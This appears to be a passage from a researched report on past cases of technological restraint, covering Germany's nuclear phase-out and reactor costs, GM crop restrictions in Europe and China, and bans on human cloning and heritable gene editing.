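*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this cost came from the higher risk of death among people who breathed the smoke from coal.

This figure depends on an estimate of how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* that the researchers trained an algorithm on hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power station's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and the limits of the grid. They ran it with and without the closures and compared the results. Coal-fired power stations and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

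In a 2020 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues reported that output from Germany's coal plants stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2017, while renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 113 gigawatts. If Germany had kept its reactors open, the new wind and solar power would have replaced more of the coal.

News reports often repeat the working paper's higher figures. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* gives the paper's total as $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths. That is about $7.9 million per death, so the total depends heavily on how much economists think people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. The death count also warrants caution, because the published range is lower. WePlanet (2026), a pro-nuclear campaign group, estimates 24,000 deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year.

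The phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store. Jarvis and his colleagues say that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think these benefits exceeded the cost. It is harder to account for the possibility that Germany might have built wind and solar power more slowly if it had kept its reactors. Deschenes says that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after the team allowed for faster investment in renewables, but nobody can observe what German politics would have been like without Fukushima.

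The utilities also gave up a lot of money. The working paper assumes that a reactor cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, and the wholesale price averaged about $71 in 2010 and $42 in 2017. At those prices, a 1.3-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would earn roughly $300 million to $600 million a year before fixed costs such as staff. The German closures therefore went against real economic pressure. They had public support, with 81 percent of Germans in favour in a 2015 survey.

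Coal replaced nuclear power in Austria and Germany, as Barnett and his colleagues' argument about substitutes would predict. It looked cheap only because its price did not account for the deaths it caused.

### Why new reactors became more expensive

Costs usually fall as people build more of something. Economists describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total built so far doubles. If the starting cost was *C* and the total has grown by a factor of *x*, the new cost is *C* × *x*^(−*b*), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20 percent, a product that initially costs 100 will cost 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and about 51 after three.

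Learning depends on repetition. Welders who have just fitted the same pipes at another site work faster, and suppliers with steady orders can invest in better tools. If the design changes halfway through construction, workers have to tear out finished work and wait for new drawings while the company pays interest on what it has already spent. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical reactor with €5 billion of construction spending, spread evenly over the building period.

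| Interest rate | Total cost if built in 5 years | Total cost if built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | €5.5 billion | €6.6 billion |
| 10 percent | €6.1 billion | €8.9 billion |

Lang (2016), in *Nuclear power learning rates*, calculated that until about 1970 reactor costs fell each time capacity doubled, by 23 percent in the United States and by 27 to 35 percent in the other countries he studied, except India. Costs then began to rise everywhere but South Korea. In the United States, they rose by 94 percent with each doubling. Four doublings would cut costs to about a third at the earlier American rate and multiply them by about fourteen at the later one.

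Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, treats the change as disrupting a transition away from fossil fuels. In his summary, *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s*, he concludes that without this disruption nuclear power could now cost about a tenth as much and could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015.

Lang is much too confident in that counterfactual, which assumes that the early trend would have continued for decades. The first reactors were small demonstration plants, and part of the fall in cost came from building bigger ones, but reactors could not keep getting bigger forever. General Electric and Westinghouse also sold about a dozen American reactors at fixed prices in the mid-1960s and lost heavily on them, so the lowest prices were below the real cost.

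*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It found that costs had risen sharply in the United States and more gently in France and some other countries, but had fallen in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* uses this history to argue against "intrinsic negative learning", the idea that reactors always get more expensive as people build more of them. Lovering and Nordhaus both worked at the institute, which supports nuclear power.

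Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison relied on overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction and so hide much of the expense of delays. Critics also pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the utility. These are serious objections to the exact trends, but the comparison still counts against the idea that rising costs are unavoidable. South Korea had conditions that favour learning. According to Greentech Media, one utility there designed, built and ran all the reactors, usually in pairs, with four to eight at many sites.

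### Safety rules and the American cost rise

American safety rules multiplied in the 1970s. In 1971 a court ruled that regulators had to review each plant's environmental effects properly. The ruling held up licences for over a year, and opponents used licensing hearings to cause further delay. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to another wave of requirements. According to the Cato Institute, changing rules forced builders, in the worst cases, to redo work to meet new standards. It adds that there were good reasons for some rules, such as those that followed the 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

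*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants over five decades. It attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the standard reactor equipment, such as the supervision of workers. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, even though experience with a design would be expected to lower costs.

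The cost of the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the increase. Workers on recent projects were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected. In its summary of the research, MIT News describes safety regulation as one of numerous causes.

Regulation and poor management overlap as causes of rising costs. A rule that requires more inspections also requires more supervisors, and workers who wait for an inspector look unproductive. Eash-Gates and her co-authors' results are good evidence against blaming regulation for the whole increase, but we can't tell from them what American reactors would have cost under the rules of 1967.

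Utilities also had less reason to finish their reactors. American electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterward. Banks' prime lending rate rose past 20 percent in 1980. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island. So safety rules slowed nuclear power in the United States, but weak demand and expensive credit would have ended the boom anyway. Most officials who wrote the rules wanted safer reactors rather than fewer, so only some of the delay was deliberate restraint.

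### France and China

France responded to the oil crisis by building reactors faster. It had little coal or gas of its own, and from 1974 its government backed a large programme by the state utility, EDF. One manufacturer supplied a few standard designs, and EDF connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999. Costs per unit of capacity still rose, but no more than doubled, according to the state auditors' 2012 figures. Repeating the same designs seems to have limited the increase.

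In 2015, France passed a law requiring the country to cut nuclear power from about three-quarters of its electricity to half by 2025. The government then postponed the deadline to 2035. EDF closed two reactors at Fessenheim in 2020, but parliament abolished the target in 2023.

China paused sooner after Fukushima than most countries with bigger anti-nuclear movements. On 16 March 2011, five days after the accident began, the State Council stopped approving new plants and ordered safety inspections of existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012 with stricter standards and only for coastal sites, although companies had already spent large sums preparing inland sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. Inland plants would rely on rivers that millions of people drink from. Officials in Wangjiang county had petitioned against the planned Pengze plant, across the Yangtze from them.

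China's restriction on inland reactors lasted far longer than its moratorium on approvals and was still in place in 2025. China also approved almost no ordinary commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018, while construction of its first imported designs ran late and electricity demand grew more slowly.

Before Fukushima, Chinese officials had talked of 70 gigawatts or more of nuclear capacity by 2020. The government later set a target of 58, and the country reached about 50. Restraint therefore delayed China's nuclear growth by a few years at most, and some of that delay had other causes. China had 13 working reactors in early 2011 and nearly 60 by 2025, when it also had about half of the reactors under construction worldwide. The government approved at least ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025.

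China could hold back inland plants at low cost because it had plenty of sites on the coast, where the richest provinces needed the power. Its builders also stayed busy throughout the 2011 pause because work continued on more than twenty already approved reactors.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas look dangerous, and governments now expect data centres and electric heating to need much more power. Several have started to undo their restraints on nuclear power, but they have found it much easier to change the law than to get reactors running.

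Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors. Parliament repealed it by a large majority in May 2025, but two more reactors shut down later that year, leaving two in operation. Their owner, the French company Engie, did not want to stay in the nuclear business. The government has been trying to buy the whole fleet since April 2026. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports large differences over the price and a new deadline of 12 December. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the prime minister has drafted laws to force a takeover if the talks fail.

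In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party opposed nuclear power from its founding in 1986. Ghulam Ali, in the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026), describes this as partly a challenge to the development model of the authoritarian government of the time. The party won power again in 2016 and passed a law requiring all six reactors to close by 2025. Voters repealed the deadline in a 2018 referendum, but each reactor still had to stop when its 40-year licence expired, and the government let them close. The last one shut in May 2025.

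Opinion then shifted further. Parliament allowed licences of up to 60 years in the month the last reactor closed. A referendum in August 2025 on restarting the Maanshan plant won a majority but too few votes to pass. On 28 November 2026 voters backed nuclear power again, and this time the 7.4 million votes in favour (62 percent) exceeded the 5 million required. According to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), the result neither repeals the remaining phase-out laws nor permits an immediate restart.

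On 23 September 2026, Italy's Senate approved a law giving the government twelve months to write rules for new reactors. The law does not authorise any plant or choose a site (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). In a June survey, about 55 percent of Italians favoured next-generation reactors.

Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017. Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026, as a counter-proposal to a popular initiative on electricity shortages. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that left-wing and centrist parties handed in more than 131,800 signatures in October to stop the change. Forcing a national vote takes 50,000, so voters will decide whether to keep the ban.

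Sweden never completed its phase-out. After a 1980 referendum, parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010, but that year ten of the twelve were still running and parliament allowed replacements. Owners closed four more by the end of 2020, mainly because electricity was cheap and the reactors needed expensive upgrades. The government has since removed the limits on new reactors and offered state loans and price guarantees. By August 2025 the state utility, Vattenfall, had narrowed its choice to two suppliers of small reactors.

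Unlike its neighbours, Germany is going ahead with its nuclear phase-out, though German opinion is closer to theirs. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. But the operators are dismantling the reactors, and in October 2025 they blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen. Each year of dismantling makes the phase-out harder for any future government to reverse.

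### What it costs to start again

Extending the life of a working reactor takes much less time than restarting a closed one. Belgium's two remaining reactors each went offline for a little over three months in 2025 for the inspections and repairs they needed to run for another ten years. Taiwan's Maanshan plant has been shut since May 2025, and the economics minister says it could restart in 2028 at the earliest. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) lists the work the owner still has to finish on ageing parts, radiation and earthquake safety.

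A country that stops building reactors has to train its workforce again when it resumes. EDF started work on Flamanville 3, in Normandy, in 2007, sixteen years after it had begun its previous reactor. It expected construction to take about five years and cost €3.3 billion. The reactor reached the grid in December 2024, after seventeen years, and EDF put the construction cost at €13.2 billion. State auditors put the total at about €23.7 billion, including interest and in more recent prices. An official inquiry in 2019 blamed a general loss of skills, along with unrealistic first estimates and poor project management.

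The United States had a longer gap. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. Some of the delays and overruns would have happened even with an experienced workforce, because both countries were also building new designs for the first time.

Small factory-made reactors are supposed to avoid the problem, but nobody has yet shown that they can in Europe. Industry estimates for Italy put one 300-megawatt unit at €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, compared with Flamanville's construction cost of about €8,100 per kilowatt before interest. Michele Governatori of the Italian think tank ECCO expects the new law to expose "the limited interest of private investors". If he is right, cost will keep reactors out of Italy even after the legal obstacles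 are removed.

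## Genetically modified crops in Europe and China

The European Union (EU) acted against genetically modified (GM) crops before the technology had spread, whereas Germany and Belgium closed nuclear reactors that had run for decades. The EU stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, two years after North American farmers began planting them on a large scale, and European farmers still grow almost none. China held back GM rice but began allowing farmers to grow GM maize and soya in the 2020s.

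A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. The only one EU farmers grow is MON810, a maize developed by the American company Monsanto. A gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) makes the plant produce a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through maize stalks. Many other GM crops survive a weedkiller, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds.

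Seed companies could charge more for patented seed, and some also sold the matching weedkiller. Farmers lost less of their crop to insects or spent less time weeding. Exporting countries, above all the United States, Canada and Argentina, needed buyers for the harvest. Those three grew 80 percent of the world's GM crops, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. European shoppers had little reason to want these crops, which made food neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper.

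### The moratorium of 1998 to 2004

The EU authorised MON810 maize in April 1998 and two modified carnations that October, then approved no other modified organisms for more than five years. At a 20-hour meeting in June 1999, its environment ministers rejected a French call for a formal moratorium after Britain objected that it would be illegal, The Independent reported. But France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg got much the same result by threatening to block new approvals.

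Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary paper, reproduces a declaration by five EU governments. They said they would seek to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. In a separate statement, seven other governments promised "a thoroughly precautionary approach". Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither.

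The five governments could block the majority needed to approve a new crop, but they could not reject the crop outright. When member states deadlocked, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could decide alone, so the halt also depended on its reluctance to overrule the five governments.

The new labelling rules took effect in April 2004. The next month the Commission approved Bt11, an insect-resistant sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta, for sale as food. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* reports that a regulatory committee and the ministers had both failed to reach a decision before the Commission acted. A week later, Syngenta said it would not sell the sweetcorn because European food companies refused to stock it, according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (2004). Syngenta's director general said the approval had no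 financial impact on it.

### The trade ruling and the 2015 law

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU denied that a moratorium existed. In September 2006, the WTO (2006) panel found that one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delays", including in the approval of 24 of the 27 products at issue. The panel also ruled against national bans on products that the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

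The EU lost on narrow grounds. The panel faulted it for taking too long and did not decide whether GM crops were safe. The panel made no recommendation on the general moratorium, which had already ended. The ruling also could not make anyone buy or plant the crops. After the EU lost the case, France banned the growing of MON810 in 2008 and Germany did so in 2009.

In 2015 a new EU directive gave such bans a firmer legal basis by letting each country refuse cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Governments no longer had to argue that an approved crop was dangerous. Howse and Horn explain in *European Communities* that, under the WTO panel's earlier reasoning, a measure with aims other than safety could be lawful without scientific evidence if it complied with other trade rules. Nineteen of the 28 member states used the directive to keep MON810 out of all or part of their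 territory.

### What Europe grows and what it imports

The table shows the GM crop area in 2024, the latest year with a full EU figure. The EU figure comes from *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) by Anses, the French food safety agency. The others come from the consultancy AgbioInvestor, some via Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*.

| Place | GM crops in 2024 (million hectares) |
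|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 |
| Brazil | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 23.8 |
| Canada | 11.7 |
| European Union | 0.07 |
| World | 209.8 |

The EU had about one in every 3,000 hectares of genetically modified crops worldwide, with 69,411 hectares in Spain and 906 in Portugal. In 2025 the world total rose to 216 million hectares, while Spain's area stayed just under 70,000.

The law explains only part of this gap. Nine countries chose not to opt out in 2015, but farmers in seven of them grow no GM maize. Demand is limited even in Spain, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Farmers there plant MON810 mainly in the Ebro valley, where the corn borer is endemic. The variety is obsolete, and conventional maize for human food sells at a better price. But the ban clearly made a difference in France,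 where farmers planted about 22,000 hectares in 2007 and had to stop the following year.

Meanwhile, European livestock kept eating GM crops. Spain imports nearly six million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year, almost all of it modified, and Guerrero reports that practically all feed on the Spanish market contains it. The EU requires a label on GM feed and on food made from GM crops, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Most food manufacturers removed GM ingredients to avoid the label, but pig and poultry farmers had no such reason to give up cheap soya.

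The restraint therefore covered growing GM crops and selling them as labelled food, but did not restrict Europe's largest use of them. Farmers in Brazil, Argentina and the United States supplied the soya. American maize growers did lose sales, because they had planted varieties that the EU had not approved. Their exports to Spain collapsed after 1998, and Spanish traders bought from suppliers such as Ukraine and Brazil instead.

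### The effect on research

Companies had little reason to develop crops they could not expect to sell. Field trials in Europe fell from a peak of 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Spain, the large EU country most open to GM crops, received notice of trials from only three organisations in the first nine months of 2025. Guerrero expects no new Spanish GM crop to reach the market within five years.

Some development of GM crops moved out of Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops intended only for Europe, including a potato that resisted late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. European farmers had grown BASF's modified starch potato, Amflora, for just two seasons. Monsanto announced in 2013 that it would withdraw its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

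European resistance also affected crops meant for other continents. CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop* reports that Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in May 2004 for lack of demand. North American wheat growers had feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. American farmers could grow GM maize and soya, most of which becomes feed, oil or fuel. But wheat goes mainly into bread, and foreign buyers could refuse it.

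### What the protesters achieved

Charlie Harrison studied the European campaign for lessons that opponents of AI could use in *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023). Public opinion turned against GM food between 1996 and 1999, and Harrison attributes much of this shift to events outside the campaigners' control. The mad cow disease crisis broke in March 1996, the month the first GM crops arrived in Europe, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event involved GM crops, but press coverage of the crops grew rapidly and became more sceptical.

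Of the campaigners' own tactics, Harrison stresses pressure on supermarkets. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and worked with the press, and the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. Other large European chains and manufacturers followed in spring 1999, shortly before the ministers' declaration. Harrison warns against overrating these victories, because national governments had already started to ban GM products in 1997.

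Harrison also calls the destruction of trial crops a success. Activists often destroyed crops secretly, to make research more expensive rather than to get publicity. In Britain, 33 of 50 such actions were covert, and one wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. Harrison says the destruction contributed to the decline in field trials, but its share is hard to estimate because the moratorium began partway through the decline and removed much of the reason to run trials.

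The campaigners also had sympathetic politicians in office, including Greens in the French and German governments. Because each country had a say in approvals, they needed to win over only a few governments to stop approvals for the whole EU. Such veto points probably mattered more than any one tactic. Harrison contrasts the EU system with that of the United States, where a central bureaucracy made the decisions. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* compares Britain with New Zealand, where protesters tried to make a moratorium permanent. The New Zealand government was determined to go ahead, the protesters failed, and active protest collapsed.

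### Estimates of the cost

Researchers at the University of Reading, led by Julian Park, estimated in 2011 that European farmers were giving up €443 million to €929 million a year by not growing GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet where these would have been useful. That is well under 1 percent of the value of EU farm output. The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because farmers would have struggled to sell GM harvests to food companies, but it is also too low in that it leaves out crops that companies abandoned, such as the blight-resistant potato.

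In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated that growing GM crops in the EU would avoid emissions of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, equal to 7.5 percent of the EU's farm emissions. They assumed that GM crops would raise European yields and so reduce the pressure to clear land elsewhere. Both assumptions are open to doubt. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence in national data that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, although insect-resistant varieties did reduce losses where pests were severe. Higher yields may also fail to reduce forest clearing.

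These estimates suggest that the restraint cost Europe a modest amount each year. The damage to poorer countries could be worse and is harder to measure. Zambia refused American GM maize as food aid during a 2002 hunger crisis, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe. The restraint seems to have made Europeans little safer, since scientific reviews have found approved GM foods as safe to eat as conventional ones. It did let people who disliked the technology avoid it in labelled food, which many of them clearly wanted.

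### China's modified rice and maize

Chinese farmers have grown Bt cotton since 1997, and most of the country's cotton has long been modified. In August 2009 the agriculture ministry gave safety certificates to two varieties of insect-resistant rice from a university in Wuhan. Rice is the staple food of most Chinese people, and no country had put a modified variety into wide commercial use. The ministry renewed the certificates in 2014, but the developers never received the further approvals they needed to sell the seed for commercial planting.

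Many Chinese people distrusted the technology and the officials who vouched for it. In 2008 contaminated milk powder had made about 300,000 infants ill. In 2012 the public learned that researchers had fed genetically modified "golden rice" to children in Hunan without properly informing their parents. Cui Yongyuan, a former state television presenter, made a film attacking GM food, and a retired general warned that it threatened national security. In a survey of about 2,000 people published in 2018, 47 percent had a negative view of GM food and 12 percent a positive one. About 14 percent thought the technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China.

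The government had other reasons to wait. China already grew nearly all the rice it needed, so it had no urgent need for insect-resistant varieties. Foreign companies also held many of the important patents. In 2013 Xi Jinping told officials to be bold in research but cautious in releasing GM crops, and not to let foreign firms take over the market. Even so, some unapproved GM rice reached consumers. Greenpeace found Bt rice on sale in Hubei in 2005, and European inspectors later found it in Chinese exports.

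China changed its policy once its need was greater and Chinese firms could supply the seed. The state company ChemChina bought Syngenta in 2017. The trade war with the United States that began in 2018 made China's dependence on imported soya look dangerous. The ministry began pilot planting of modified maize and soya in 2021 and licensed companies to sell the seed at the end of 2023. China's GM area grew by 79 percent in 2025, the fastest rise of any major producer, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

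Public opinion probably influenced the Chinese government. Officials had reason to fear being blamed for a food scandal, and the order in which they released the crops is consistent with that fear. They released cotton first, then maize and soya, which mostly feed animals, and they have still not released rice. But opponents had no election, court or blocking minority they could use to force the government to stay cautious. It could end its restraint when its own priorities changed, and there is little sign that public opinion had to change first.

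### Europe's law on gene-edited crops

Newer methods, especially the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can change a plant's existing DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that crops made this way fell under the GM rules, which led to eight years of argument over whether to exempt them. The EU adopted a new law on 17 June 2026. European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that it divides the plants into two categories:

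- NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plants count as conventional ones.
- NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the GM rules, including risk assessment and authorisation.

Food from NGT-1 crops needs no consumer label, although the seed must be labelled, and governments can't use the 2015 opt-out against these crops. The law exempts them from the two measures that did most to keep GM crops out of Europe after 2004. A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

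At Parliament's request, the NGT-1 category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the traits that made GM crops profitable elsewhere. The old restraint therefore still applies to crops like MON810. The rest of the law applies two years after it enters into force, so gene-edited crops will remain under the GM rules until mid-2028.

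## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

No government has approved a pregnancy that begins with a gene-edited human embryo, although the European Union has relaxed its rules on gene-edited crops. Human cloning has met similar resistance since 1997. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, but one Chinese scientist has produced three gene-edited children. The bans may deserve less credit than they seem to, because both techniques were dangerous and very few people needed either of them to have a healthy baby.

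### How cloning works

Reproductive cloning means making a child with almost the same DNA as an existing person. A biologist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of one of that person's body cells, such as a skin cell. If the egg starts to divide, a doctor can transfer the embryo to a woman's womb.

The main danger is that a body cell has switched off many genes that an embryo needs. The egg has to switch them back on quickly, but often does so incompletely. Most cloned embryos die before birth, and some of the animals born alive have faulty lungs or hearts.

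In February 1997 the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep that Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues had cloned from an adult's udder cell. They had started with 277 eggs. Later teams cloned other species, also with many failures:

| Animal | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep (Dolly, 1996) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
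| Cat (2001) | 87 | 8 | 1 |
| Dog (2005) | 1,095 | 123 | 2, one of which soon died |
| Monkey, from fetal cells (2017) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Monkey, from adult cells (2017) | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which soon died |

### National bans and the United Nations vote

Within two weeks of the news about Dolly, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off voluntarily. European countries began signing a protocol against human cloning in January 1998. Britain passed a law against it in 2001, less than three weeks after a court found that existing rules did not cover cloned embryos. The US Congress never passed a ban, because many senators opposed any bill that also outlawed research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its stem cells without starting a pregnancy.

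The same dispute blocked a treaty that France and Germany had proposed in 2001. Governments agreed that cloning babies should be banned, but the United States and its allies wanted to ban research cloning too. In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79.

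On 8 March 2005, the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration that called on governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity. According to the United Nations (2005), 84 countries voted for it, 34 against, and 37 abstained. Another 36 were absent (UN News, *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning*, 2005), so fewer than half of the members supported it.

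The vote understates opposition to cloned babies. BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* explains that Britain and many others, which did not want to permit them, voted no because the text did not explicitly allow research cloning.

### Cloned pets but no cloned child

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also said they had achieved cloned pregnancies but offered no proof.

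Companies have meanwhile cloned animals legally for more than twenty years. A Californian firm sold a cloned cat for $50,000 in 2004, and the Texas company ViaGen has charged about the same to clone a dog. The Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso has ridden several clones of his best mare in a single match. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration judged food from cloned cattle, pigs and goats to be as safe as ordinary food. In 2013 a team in Oregon led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. Scientists therefore had the skill to attempt a cloned pregnancy, and some people were willing to pay a lot for a genetic copy.

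Animal cloning companies can accept failures that a human clinic could not. Judging by the monkey experiments, a company trying to clone a person would have needed dozens of women to carry pregnancies, most of which would have miscarried. Few doctors would have taken part even if it had been legal. The United States has no federal statute against human cloning, and many states have no ban, yet no cloned child has appeared there either. But the FDA claimed authority over human cloning in 1998, so nobody could have run a clinic openly.

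Sandberg's explanation, that demand was very low, fits these facts. Most infertile couples could use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, or donated eggs or sperm. Stem cell researchers also gained an alternative in 2006 and 2007, when Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary body cells, first from mice and then from people, into cells much like embryonic ones without using eggs. This removed the main scientific reason to perfect human cloning. The bans probably prevented few births, but they helped keep reputable doctors and investors out of the field.

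### Why editing an embryo is risky

Doctors already use gene editing to treat patients by changing cells in the blood or liver, and the patients' children do not inherit these changes. In heritable editing, a biologist alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo. Every cell that grows from it carries the change, including the future child's own eggs or sperm, so all later generations can inherit it.

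Heritable gene editing also usually uses CRISPR, which cuts the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the cut in the desired way. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that CRISPR may cut in the wrong place, that the cell may delete or insert DNA during the repair, and that sometimes a whole chromosome disappears. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, avoid cutting through both strands of the DNA. In one study of prime editing in body cells, there was less than one unwanted insertion or deletion for every 500 edits.

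A better tool would not completely solve the problem of checking the result. CRISPR may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, producing what biologists call a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could find the right edit in those and miss a harmful one elsewhere. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who worked on embryo editing in Oregon and now works for a start-up, told Undark that a company could overcome this for specific diseases within a few years, at great expense.

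### The 2015 summit and the American budget clause

In 2015 a Chinese team led by Huang Junjiu reported the first editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December scientists from more than 50 countries met in Washington for the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing. The organisers said that laboratory research on embryos should continue, but that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

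The same month, Congress added a clause of about 100 words to the federal spending bill. A company needs the FDA's permission to test a gene therapy on people, and the clause bars the agency from spending money to receive any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. No such application can take effect. The clause does not stop privately funded laboratory work.

The clause lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, left it out of his draft. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that he accepted its return as a safeguard until other committees wrote a proper law. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that it was "a blanket denial" whatever the merits of a case, but she accepted it too. The other committees have still not produced a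 permanent law.

Patients can avoid an American rule by travelling. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy from an embryo in which he had replaced the mother's faulty mitochondria, small structures with a little DNA of their own. Zhang had prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA later told him that the clause prevented it from even reviewing the procedure.

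### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. In November 2018, just before the second international summit, he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born in 2019. Clinics could already protect children from their fathers' infections by washing the sperm, so the editing was not needed for that purpose.

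The summit had no way to enforce its position. China's 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cells prohibited what He did but, as Zou and colleagues point out, set no specific charge or sentence. The hospital ethics system also failed, and He's team used forged ethics documents. Several scientists abroad knew about the project but gave no public warning. As with the 1974 pause, nobody inspected laboratories for compliance.

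The scientific advice had also become less clear since 2015. A 2017 report from the American national academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight. He Jiankui's experiment met neither condition, but a scientist could have read the report as encouragement. He seems to have wanted to be first at least as much as he wanted money.

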